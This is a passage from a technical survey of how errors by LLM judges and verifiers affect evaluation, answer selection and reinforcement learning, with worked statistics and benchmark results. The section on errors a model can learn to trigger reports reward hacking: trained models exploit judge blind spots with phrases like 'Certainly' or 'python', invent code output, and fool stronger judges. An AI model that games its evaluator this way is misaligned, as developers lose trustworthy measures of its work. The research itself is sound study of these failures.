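Two errors on the same answer can produce a correct verdict. With the example's rates, the tool fails a good answer and the judge misreads the fail as a pass for 0.16% of good answers. The tool passes a bad answer and the judge misreads the pass as a fail for 0.05% of bad ones. Consistent errors can cancel more completely. If a program has its comparison reversed and the judge also reads "True" as a fail, $a-b$ and $u-v$ are both negative, so their product is positive. The verdicts are then mostly right, but fixing only one of the two mistakes would make them mostly wrong.

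Errors in opposite directions on different answers can cancel in the average, but the individual answers are still misjudged. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge that matched recommended titles with catalog entries made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 errors shifted the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

Errors shared by the model and the judge are more dangerous than independent ones. A model asked to convert $0.29 to cents might use the truncating expression `int(0.29*100)` and reply 28. If the judge checks the reply with the same expression, the interpreter prints 28 and the judge accepts the wrong answer. Their agreement is not evidence that the answer is correct, because both made the same mistake. A judge with an average false acceptance rate of 8.9% will still accept such an answer almost every time.

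Repeated votes don't correct errors that the judge makes on every run. Suppose a judge's false acceptance rate is 8.8%. If every bad answer has an independent 8.8% chance of being accepted on each run, a majority of three runs accepts only 2.2% of bad answers. But the rate would also be 8.8% if the judge accepted 5% of bad answers on every run and each of the rest 4% of the time. A majority of three would then accept 5.4%, and no number of votes would bring the rate below 5%.

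*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a guarantee for majority votes. It assumes that each bad candidate has at most a one-in-three chance of acceptance on each trial, and that the trials are independent once the candidate is fixed. Under these assumptions, an odd number of votes of at least $18\ln(M/\delta)$ keeps the probability of any false selection in $M$ selection calls below $\delta$. For 100 calls and a 5% risk, that means 137 votes per call. The one-in-three limit has to hold for every bad candidate, not just on average, because voting makes acceptance more likely for any candidate that the judge wrongly accepts more than half the time.

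Voting can lower the share of accepted answers that are good. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that this happens exactly when voting multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. For example, suppose a judge accepts each good answer on 90% of runs. Among bad answers, it accepts three in ten on 70% of runs and the rest on 5%. If half of all answers are good, then 79% of those accepted in a single run are good. After very many votes, the judge accepts all the good answers and three in ten bad ones, so the share falls to 77%. Iyengar found that real judges met the condition on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but not on the science questions of GPQA. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

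Using different models as judges helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the judges carry about as much evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51, and their unanimous agreement counted for no more than that. Two of the judges in that study differed only in their training seed, and their errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Repeated runs of a single judge should overlap even more.

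A tool can break this dependence if its errors have a different source from the judges' errors. But if several judges write the truncating expression, the interpreter gives them all the same wrong number.

### Correcting an average

In the example, the judge accepts 25.7% of the answers, although only 20% are good. Anyone who knows the judge's two acceptance rates can recover the true share. Let $\theta$ be that share and $p$ the share accepted. Accepted answers are either good or bad, so

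$$p = \theta \times \text{true acceptance rate} + (1-\theta) \times \text{false acceptance rate}$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p - \text{false acceptance rate}}{\text{true acceptance rate} - \text{false acceptance rate}} = \frac{0.25748-0.0887}{0.9326-0.0887} = 0.20$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator for language-model judges and estimates the two rates from a calibration set of answers with known labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the bias with a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. That judge would give a score of 30% to a system that got everything wrong and 90% to a perfect one.

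The correction matters most when good answers are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge correctly identified 87.1% of matching pairs and 96.8% of non-matching pairs. The formula corrects an observed match rate of 5% to 2.1%, but barely changes a rate of 20%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a poor judge makes the estimate unstable, because the denominator $D$ is then small. In the worked example, measuring the false acceptance rate one percentage point too low raises the estimate from 20% to 20.9%. For a judge with rates of 60% and 40%, the same error raises it to 23.8%. Small calibration sets cause large errors in the measured rates. In the catalog study, one dataset had only three labeled titles from outside the catalog,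 and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The formula also can't produce a positive estimate when the judge flags no defects, whatever its error rates are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged none in a batch of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23.

The formula also cannot correct individual verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to individual rewards, subtracting the false acceptance rate from each reward of 1 or 0 and dividing the result by $D$. With the example's rates, every accepted answer gets 1.08 and every rejected answer gets −0.11. These scores have the right average among good answers and among bad ones, but a bad poem that the judge accepted still gets the same 1.08 as an accepted good one.

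### Choosing the best of many answers

Developers often have a model write several answers and submit one that the judge accepts. Drawing more answers makes it likelier that at least one is good, but it also gives bad answers more chances to be accepted. Iyengar derives the resulting probability of success when the system picks at random among the accepted answers. If $s$ is the chance that the judge accepts any one answer and $P$ is the share of accepted answers that are good, $N$ independent answers to one question give

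$$S_N = P\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The expression in parentheses is the chance that the judge accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The chance of success therefore levels off at $P$. The table shows this, using the rates above, for a question on which 20% of the model's answers are good.

| Answers drawn | Perfect checker | Tool's verdict alone | Judge reading the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
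| 1 | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| 5 | 67% | 65% | 56% |
| 10 | 89% | 86% | 69% |
| 20 | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| 100 | 100% | 96% | 72% |

With one answer, the judge's errors hardly matter. With 20 answers, they cost 23 percentage points compared with using the tool's verdict directly.

The limit is lower for hard questions. If only 2% of the model's answers are good, only 18% of the answers the judge accepts are good, so drawing answers until the judge accepts one will usually end with a bad answer. If the model can't solve the question at all, every accepted answer is bad. Such questions aren't rare. Iyengar calculates that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time, would solve 96% of problems within ten attempts if all were equally hard. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

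*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the more attempts a model needs before one is accepted, the more likely the accepted answer is to be wrong, so the number of attempts is a rough warning sign. A check by human experts showed the same trend, but language models used for the same check underestimated the problem. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) adds a penalty for submitting code that passes its tests but contains a bug. If that penalty is high enough compared with the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts is zero.

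Many systems submit the answer with the highest score instead of choosing at random among accepted ones. The limit then depends on the share of good answers among those with the highest scores. Iyengar points out that this share can be higher or lower than $P$. It will be lower if the judge gives its top scores to answers that exploit one of its blind spots, and a system is more likely to find such an answer as it draws more answers.

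### Learning from noisy verdicts

Reinforcement learning also selects answers, but it then trains the model to produce more answers like them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt. A verifier scores each answer, usually as 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with above-average scores more likely.

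The average score is the true acceptance rate for good answers and the false acceptance rate for bad ones. Subtracting the group's average leaves their difference, $D$, as the signal. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for $q$, the probability that the model gives a bad answer to a prompt:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{D}{\sigma(q)}\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(q)$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The remaining factors are positive, so bad answers become rarer if $D$ is positive and more common if it is negative. If $D$ is zero, learning pushes in neither direction. As long as $D$ is positive, errors in the verdicts slow learning but don't change where the model ends up.

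Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that initially solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. They flipped the verdicts of real tests at chosen rates and did five training runs of 1,410 steps for each setting.

| $D$ | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
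| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results follow the predicted order, but the training runs were too short to test whether noisy verdicts eventually lead to the same accuracy as clean ones. In theory, they do not if the developer adds the common penalty for diverging from the original model, because the model then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and that point depends on $D$.

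The two rows with $D=0.3$ show that false acceptances harm training more than false rejections do. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the opposite, with faster progress when there are no false rejections. The equation itself fits the result better. On a prompt for which 12.8% of answers are good, the scores vary much more when the verifier accepts 70% of bad answers than when it rejects 70% of good ones. Since the method divides by the scores' standard deviation, $\sigma(q)$, learning should start more than twice as fast when the verifier rejects good answers.

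*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found that wrongly accepting bad answers does more harm than wrongly rejecting good ones, this time at lower error rates, with a different model and six benchmarks. Wrongly rejecting 10% of good answers lowered the average score from 48.4 to 47.8, while wrongly accepting 10% of bad ones lowered it to 46.8. This is another reason to worry more about false accepts than false rejects when a judge reads tool output.

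Errors at the same rate can also have different effects depending on how they are grouped. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and inverted 10% of the test results. When they inverted the results for whole groups of answers, the final score was 0.883, compared with 0.884 without noise. The score was 0.863 when they inverted the results for individual answers and 0.852 when they inverted individual test results. With whole groups, even a 20% noise rate lowered the score by less than one percentage point on average, though the confidence interval includes a loss of nearly three. They redrew the noise each time a prompt came up, so no bad answer was reliably accepted.

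In the same study, language models replaced the tests and predicted whether each test would pass, without running the code. The peak score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. These are single runs, but they suggest that an actual judge's errors can do far more harm than moderate random noise.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, collects error rates for several kinds of verifier. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $D$ was about 0.90. A language model judge wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a $D$ of about 0.50. Cai and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward in training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.3% to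 31.6% with a rule-based checker, but only to 27.0% with a language model judge. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average rose from 12.6% to 15.9% with the checker and fell to 8.7% with the judge.

A model can improve in training even when $D$ is zero, as it is for random rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether the training method amplified habits the Qwen model already had or the model had seen the benchmark before. Either way, an improvement after training doesn't prove that the judge gave a useful signal.

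### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The equation treats $D$ as if the model couldn't influence it. This is reasonable for random errors, but a judge's errors usually depend on what the answer contains. In the worked example, $v=0.08$ could mean that the judge accepts a random 8% of failed answers. It could also mean that the judge always overrules a fail when the answer contains a reassuring phrase that appears in 8% of bad answers. These two judges have the same error rates at the start of training, but the model can learn to use the phrase in every answer, and the second judge's false acceptance rate then approaches 100%.

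*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) planted errors of this kind in an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers, then trained models with it. The figures below are for OLMo3-7B, as Gupta and Joshi report them.

| Planted error | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

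When the triggering phrase was "Certainly", the model began its answers with the word and usually still did the arithmetic correctly, so accuracy stopped improving but didn't collapse. When the phrase was "python", the model learned to write code it couldn't run, followed by made-up output. The results differed because of the behavior that came with each word. Egashira and colleagues found that collapse was likely when the triggering phrase was common at the start of training and was associated with worse-than-average answers.

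Initial error rates didn't predict these outcomes. In one test, the checker accepted sums that were slightly too high or too low. Accepting errors in only one direction lowered the initial false acceptance rate but made training results worse. False rejections did less harm because the model could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept learning.

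Similar failures occur with real judges. Gupta and Joshi cite one training run in which 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another study, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with ordinary judges kept earning higher rewards from those judges while their scores from a stronger judge began to fall. Models trained with judges that reason first scored very well with the stronger judge too, but according to Gupta and Joshi, this was partly because their outputs fooled it as well.

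Persistent errors don't always lead to collapse. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 Python tasks with either the original tests (about three per task) or about 100 extra tests per task. The original tests accept the same wrong programs every time, and they inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the two trained models differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. The share of wrongly accepted programs was at its long-run level from the first steps. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and training apparently didn't teach it to seek out gaps in the tests.

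Zhang's result comes from small models trained for 400 steps, with a fixed rule for turning test results into scores. A learned judge gives the model being trained more to exploit, because the wording of an answer can change how the judge interprets a failed test, even though it can't change the test's output. Whether the model learns to exploit such a weakness also depends on which model is trained. Gupta and Joshi note that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model. For AI agent tasks, they found audits of the verifiers but no training studies.

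Selection and training also undermine the Rogan–Gladen correction, which assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a developer measured a false acceptance rate of 8.9% on the original model's answers. If training has made the model produce more of the wrong answers that the judge tends to accept, the developer can't use that rate to correct the trained model's average. The developer has to label a fresh sample of the trained model's answers and measure both error rates again.

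## How much of a tool's accuracy reaches the judge's score

In the worked example, most wrong acceptances happened because the judge misread the tool's correct fail result. Few experiments on real judges measure how often this happens. Most report only how often the final verdict matches a label, so readers have to estimate the loss by comparing the judge with a programmed check. If the check would get every answer right and a judge with an interpreter gets 80%, the judge lost 20 points somewhere between choosing the call and giving the score. This comparison works best when a program can test the whole requirement.

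### TIR-Judge on requirements that a program can check

IFEval, the source of the letter with at least 40 Os, is a collection of prompts whose requirements a program can check. Xu and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers to IFEval prompts from a larger benchmark called PPE. They don't describe how PPE's labels were produced. If IFEval's own checking programs produced them, those programs would score 100% on the pairs by construction. If people or models helped produce the labels, some of the errors counted against the judges may be errors in the labels.

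Xu and colleagues trained two small general models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, as judges, using a variant of GRPO with eight judgments per example. The roughly 26,000 training examples covered instruction following, mathematics, programming, general helpfulness and safety. A verdict gets a reward only if it matches the label. When the judge scores answers one at a time, a match requires only that the better answer get the higher score. Scores of 9 and 8 therefore get the same reward as 10 and 1, so the judge never learns what score a failed requirement deserves.

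The trained judge has two versions. TIR-Judge-Distill first imitates about 10,000 successful judgments by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and then goes through reinforcement learning. TIR-Judge-Zero has no teacher and starts with reinforcement learning, then writes four judgments per prompt. The researchers keep one that earned the full reward, preferably a short one or one with few tool calls. They fine-tune the original model on the kept judgments before another round of reinforcement learning, and run this cycle twice.

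The table shows accuracy on the IFEval pairs.

| Judge | Scores each answer separately | Chooses between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with interpreter | 34.0% | 60.8% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 77.8% | 80.8% |
| TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with interpreter | 73.5% | 84.0% |

Untrained Qwen3-8B's 34.0% with an interpreter is the oddest result here. When a judge scores answers separately, a tie counts as half right, so a judge that gave every answer a 7 would get 50%. To fall so far below that, Qwen3-8B must have either often scored the wrong answer higher or often failed to give a usable score. Xu and colleagues don't explain the drop. The model could make some use of the tool, since the interpreter raised its accuracy a little when it saw both answers at once, and from 64.2% to 72.4% on mathematics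 problems when it scored answers separately.

Gemini's accuracy sometimes fell with tools on other benchmarks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a limit on the number of turns, since the model made too many calls and in some cases never finished properly. If Qwen did the same on IFEval, part of its drop would have a cause other than misreading.

The trained judges, Zero and Distill, still fall 22 and 17 points short of 100% when they score answers separately. Crashes are unlikely to explain much of this gap. Neither judge had any runtime errors, and their syntax error rates were 1.20% for Zero and 3.65% for Distill. Xu and colleagues don't say what these are percentages of, but Distill had three times Zero's rate and still scored higher. Ties may account for a few points, since both judges gained about three points when they had to choose between the answers directly.

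That leaves 19 points for Zero and 14 for Distill. Xu and colleagues don't separate errors in the calls from cases where the judge misread or overruled the output. They also don't report how often the judge gave the wrong verdict even though the interpreter had returned enough to determine the right one.

The paper attributes the improvement from training to better code and better reasoning. The code must have improved in more than its ability to run, because syntax errors fell by less than four points while accuracy with separate scores rose by 44 or more. In a controlled comparison, judges trained on the same data with the interpreter disabled did worse on reasoning and instruction following, and slightly better on chat and safety. The interpreter therefore added something that the training examples alone didn't, but this comparison doesn't separate the effects of calling the tool, reading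 its output and reaching a verdict.

On pairs of Python programs from the same benchmark, the trained 8B judges chose correctly only 61% to 69% of the time, although they could run both programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 86.5% of the time without running anything and 85.2% with an interpreter. Counting the Os in a letter takes one line of code, but to expose a faulty program, a judge has to find an input on which it fails, and an interpreter doesn't supply one.

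Xu and colleagues ran another experiment that gives a lower bound on how much accuracy the judge loses. They took several answers by Qwen2.5-72B to each of IFEval's 541 prompts, had judges pick one answer per prompt, and counted how many of the picks passed.

| Method of picking | Picks that passed, of 541 |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no picking | 446 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, separate scores | 459 |
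| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, pairwise comparisons | 476 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 4B, choice from a list | 482 |

At least 482 prompts had a passing answer, because the 4B judge found one that many times. The actual number may be higher, since the paper doesn't report it. A program that picked any passing answer would have succeeded on every such prompt, so the 8B judge with separate scores missed a passing answer at least 23 times. The same 8B judge succeeded on 17 more prompts when it compared answers in pairs, so the verdict's format matters even when the tool stays the same. Separate scores from 1 to 10 probably leave many answers tied at the top.

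### Themis and the altered weather report

Themis (2023) is the oldest of these systems, and its results are mainly of historical interest. It is built on Vicuna-7B, an early chatbot model. A separate layer produces the reward, so tool output can be misread twice, first when the model writes its rationale and again when the layer converts all the preceding text into a number.

Li and colleagues trained their tool-using reward model on 13,604 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and tested it on 1,469 more. They compared it with an ordinary reward model built on Vicuna-7B without tools. They trained both models either on one tool's questions at a time or on all the questions together.

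| Questions | No tools, trained on one tool's questions | Themis, trained on one tool's questions | No tools, trained on all | Themis, trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 98.05% | 98.70% | 94.16% | 98.05% |
| Weather | 86.08% | 100% | 83.54% | 100% |
| Translator | 34.33% | 88.40% | 33.67% | 90.91% |
| Google search | 65.13% | 76.12% | 72.39% | 64.92% |

The calculator barely helped in the first kind of training. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 154 pairs, so the whole gain would be one pair. A small model that calculates unreliably scored 98% without a calculator, so the wrong answers must have been easy to spot some other way. The test was too easy to show how much of a calculator's accuracy reaches the reward.

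With mixed training, Themis did 7.5 points worse on search questions than the reward model that couldn't search. Li and colleagues attribute this to the data, much of which came from varied sources such as Reddit and overlapped with other categories. The search results may also have been unhelpful, or Themis may have misread them. A programmed check can't serve as a standard of comparison here, because no short program can decide which of two answers to an open question is better.

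Li and colleagues also tested directly whether a judge's score follows its tool. They selected cases that Themis had judged correctly and changed the tool output. In their example, a user asks about the weather in New York, and both the right answer and the weather service's report are "Sunny". They changed the report to "Raining", so that "Sunny" counted as wrong. If Themis ignored its tool, it would still score "Sunny" higher, and its accuracy would fall sharply. Li and colleagues observed "only a marginal decrease in accuracy" and concluded that the model's predictions align with the tool output.

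This is a good design because it changes the output and leaves the question and the answers alone. But Li and colleagues don't report the size of the decrease, the number of cases or a breakdown by tool. They write that they also "adjusted its states" but don't explain what that involved. If they rewrote the rationale to match the changed output, the test would cover only the last layer and skip the step in which the model interprets that output. They also chose cases that Themis had already got right, which probably leaves out many of those in which it disregarded its tool.

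Even a perfect result would show only that the tool's output drives the judge's score. The altered report was false, so a judge that follows it is relying on a wrong output. A judge that accepted everything its tools returned would also pass the test.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the written rationale matters. When they left it out of the training objective, accuracy fell from 99.31% to 68.72% on questions that required several tools in sequence, but by only 1.5 points on search questions.

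### AJ-Bench

AJ-Bench has 155 tasks and 516 recorded attempts by AI agents in web search, files and databases, and office software. The judge decides whether each attempt succeeded, either from the record alone or with tools. Shi and colleagues report results as F1, which combines the share of accepted attempts that were successful with the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted. With tools, average F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

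F1 can make a lenient judge look better than it is. The published error rates imply that 58 of the 129 attempts at file tasks succeeded, as did 47 of the 100 at database tasks. A judge that accepted every attempt would get an F1 of 62 on the file tasks and 64 on the database tasks, while GPT-5 mini with tools got about 67 on both. The average also gives a lot of weight to the office tasks, where GPT-5 mini made its largest gains, because they supply three of its seven parts but only 104 of the 516 attempts.

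The acceptance rates are more informative. "Deep search" in the table means questions that take several steps of research.

| Judge and task | True acceptance rate, no tools | True acceptance rate, tools | False acceptance rate, no tools | False acceptance rate, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, files | 65.5% | 74.7% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, databases | 73.8% | 70.9% | 45.9% | 34.6% |
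| GPT-5 mini, deep search | 62.5% | 72.4% | 39.3% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, files | 69.5% | 91.4% | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, databases | 88.7% | 93.6% | 69.8% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, deep search | 50.7% | 82.6% | 20.6% | 36.1% |

(The paper also prints lower true acceptance rates for DeepSeek on databases, but its other figures agree with the ones above.)

For files and databases, Shi and colleagues took the labels from checking scripts and then corrected them by hand, so the scripts would score close to 100% against those labels. DeepSeek could open the same files and still accepted 49% of the failed attempts. Tools made it much better at recognizing success but hardly changed its false acceptance rate. On deep search, tools raised that rate by 15 points. Using this judge as a reward would mostly add false acceptances, the more harmful kind of error.

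Some of that shortfall comes from interpreting the task rather than from reading. The person who wrote a script knew which files had to end up where, but the judge had to work this out from the task's wording, as with the duplicate files.

Shi and colleagues also sorted DeepSeek's failures by cause. The table gives the shares for the version without explicit reasoning.

| Task | Missing tool call | Wrong tool | Misinterpreted output | Wrong reasoning from correct evidence |
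|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep search | 4% | 2% | 40% | 54% |
| Wide search | 12% | Negligible | 57% | 31% |
| Files | 4.9% | 2.4% | 56.1% | 36.6% |
| Databases | 6.1% | 3.0% | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Excel | 20.0% | Negligible | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Word | Negligible | Negligible | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| PowerPoint | 22.2% | Negligible | 66.7% | 11.1% |

At face value, 78% to 100% of the failures arose after a tool had returned something useful. Shi and colleagues give no counts, but their percentages are consistent with 41 failures for files and 33 for databases, which is about what the error rates imply for one run. The PowerPoint percentages are consistent with nine failures. If those counts are right, DeepSeek misinterpreted an output and reached the wrong verdict in 23 of the 129 file attempts (18%) and 16 of the 100 database attempts.

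This figure is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring a misreading rate, and it is probably too high because the category includes cases like the neural network bug, which doesn't look like a misreading. Shi and colleagues don't state who sorted the failures or how often two people would have agreed. The total of the last two columns is therefore more reliable than the split between them.

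More reasoning didn't reliably raise F1. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek scored 77.3 without explicit reasoning and 77.1 with it. Allowing DeepSeek more turns with its tools helped in the task groups where Shi and colleagues tried it, especially when the limit had been very low. Some failures therefore occurred because the judge ran out of turns before collecting the evidence it needed.

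The benefit of tools also depends on the model and the software around it. With tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on wide search and PowerPoint, but its F1 on files fell from 69.8 to 62.7. When Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini in a different agent framework, it did worse on wide search with tools than without them. The groups are small, so single results like these could change with a new sample.

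### Mixed results in mathematics and code

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) added tools to existing judges without training the judges. A language model first selects the tools that suit the answers: a fact checker that searches the web, a code tool or a mathematics checker. After the selected tools run, a model reads their reports and picks the better answer. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge.

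The code tool is a language model with an interpreter. It writes tests, runs them over several steps, and passes only its final conclusion to the judge. The judge then interprets that conclusion without seeing the raw output, so if the tool misreads a failed test, the judge can't use the output to correct the error.

The gains were largest on hard programming problems from the APPS collection. Each of the 310 pairs consists of a reference solution and a failing program by GPT-4. With the detailed ArenaHard prompt, GPT-4o picked the right program 38% of the time without tools and 72% of the time with them. Choosing by the tests that come with APPS would be right about 100% of the time, assuming that the reference solutions pass them. The judge didn't have those tests, so some of the 28-point shortfall must come from the tests it used instead being too weak to expose the fault.

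A judge's accuracy without tools also affects how large its gain looks. On APPS, all the judges without tools scored between 26% and 42%, which is worse than guessing. Findeis and colleagues suspect that these judges favored GPT-4's style. Accuracy on Themis's translation questions also started below chance, at 34%, and rose to 88% with tools. In such cases, part of the gain comes from stopping the judge from relying on a misleading cue, so a gain of 34 or 54 points is weak evidence of how precisely the judge reads the tool's output.

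The effect of tools on judging mathematics depended on the test. Findeis and colleagues built one test from 116 school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, pairing its wrong answer with the correct one. Their system chose correctly in only about 56% of pairs, roughly seven pairs more than guessing, and every version with tools did worse than GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt and no tools. On RewardMATH, a set of 483 problems with wrong solutions drawn at random from nine candidates, tools raised the same judge's accuracy from 87.9% to 92.6%. With a minimal prompt, tools raised accuracy from 75.4% to 92.8%.

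The results probably differ because the first set contains only problems on which GPT-4o makes mistakes. When the same model writes the checking program, it may repeat its mistake. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and the two sets differ in other ways.

Tools made judges less accurate on easy programming tasks. GPT-4-class judges already picked the correct program more than 97% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark's HumanEval tasks, and their accuracy fell by up to nine percentage points when they could run code. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the code tool added noise. A judge that is nearly always right from reading the code has little to gain from running it, and a badly written test can turn a correct judgment into a wrong one.

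GPT-4o's accuracy also stayed about the same or fell when it was given an interpreter and web search directly, without the paper's steps for choosing tools and combining results. With the ArenaHard prompt, it often stopped following the required output format, so many judgments contained no readable verdict. This supports the suspicion, raised by Qwen3-8B's 34%, that a tool can lower a judge's accuracy by disrupting how it reports its verdict.

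Findeis and colleagues checked 30 failures on chat and safety prompts by hand. Nine involved the wrong tool, such as a fact checker applied to a request the model should have refused. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools, and six failures were in both groups. The check had no category for misread tool output, and the tools were designed for areas other than chat and safety.

Findeis and colleagues also tested Themis on their own data, where it agreed with the labels 48.0% to 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Themis's code tool needs ready-made tests for each question, and most of their data doesn't include them. They also can't rule out a mistake in their setup. Still, the result is a reason not to generalize from Themis's high scores on its own test set.

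### BigCodeReward

In most of these experiments a model decides what to run, but *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which the model doesn't make that choice. The data come from a website, also called BigCodeArena, where people ask for a program, receive two from anonymous models, and see both run before they vote. The benchmark, BigCodeReward, uses about 4,700 of these conversations to compare judges that receive only the code with judges that also receive the execution results, such as screenshots of the finished web page.

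Zhuo and colleagues report that most models agree with the human votes substantially more often when they are given the results of running the programs. In their example, two programs for a photo gallery look equally reasonable as code, but only one produces a working grid of pictures. The platform runs the programs, so a judge can't lose accuracy by writing a bad tool call. If a model does worse with the results than without them, the cause must be how it handles them.

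The labels are people's preferences, so there is no programmed check to compare with. Voters could choose either program, a tie or "both bad", and they had to consider design and ease of maintenance as well as correctness. They could also click through the running program and edit its code, while a screenshot shows only one moment of it. Even a judge that read every screenshot perfectly would therefore disagree with some of the votes.

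### What these designs can attribute to reading

The experiments differ in how much they hold fixed, which limits what each one can reveal about the reading step.

| Experiment | Who decides what to run | What a programmed check would score | Evidence about reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge on IFEval | The judge | 100%, if IFEval's programs made the labels | Indirect: crashes and ties explain only part of the loss |
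| Themis, altered output | The judge, before the alteration | Not applicable, since the test asks whether the score follows the output | Direct, but without figures |
| AJ-Bench, files and databases | The judge | Close to 100% | Failures sorted by cause, with loose categories |
| Findeis and colleagues on APPS | A model inside the code tool | About 100% | None, since two models read in sequence |
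| BigCodeReward | The platform | No such check exists | The effect of adding results, mixed with differences in taste |

TIR-Judge and the file tasks in AJ-Bench give the clearest estimates of the total loss in accuracy, because a program could have done nearly all of the judging. Both losses are large, but reading the tool's output is only one of several steps that could have caused them. Themis's altered outputs and BigCodeReward come closer to isolating what happens after the tool returns its output, but Themis gives no numbers for this, and BigCodeReward has no standard of correctness that a program could apply.

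Researchers could fill much of this gap with existing logs. For each IFEval judgment by TIR-Judge, they could apply a fixed scoring rule to the tool outputs the judge received, such as comparing a printed word count with the required minimum. If the rule gives the right verdict and the judge doesn't, the judge misread or overruled the output. If both are wrong, the tool call was probably at fault. None of these papers reports such a comparison.

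## Scoring designs that leave less to the judge's reading

If a judge often misreads or overrules its tools' output, the developer can hand some of the judge's work to ordinary code. In the poem example, the judge has to write a call that tests the length (premise 2), read the output correctly (premise 3) and base its verdict on that output (premise 4). The table lists four designs, each leaving less to the judge than the one before.

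| Design | Call tests the requirement (premise 2) | Output read correctly (premise 3) | Output fixes the score (premise 4) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program prints the comparison | Up to the judge | More likely, since the judge no longer compares numbers | Up to the judge | The judge must put the right limit into the program |
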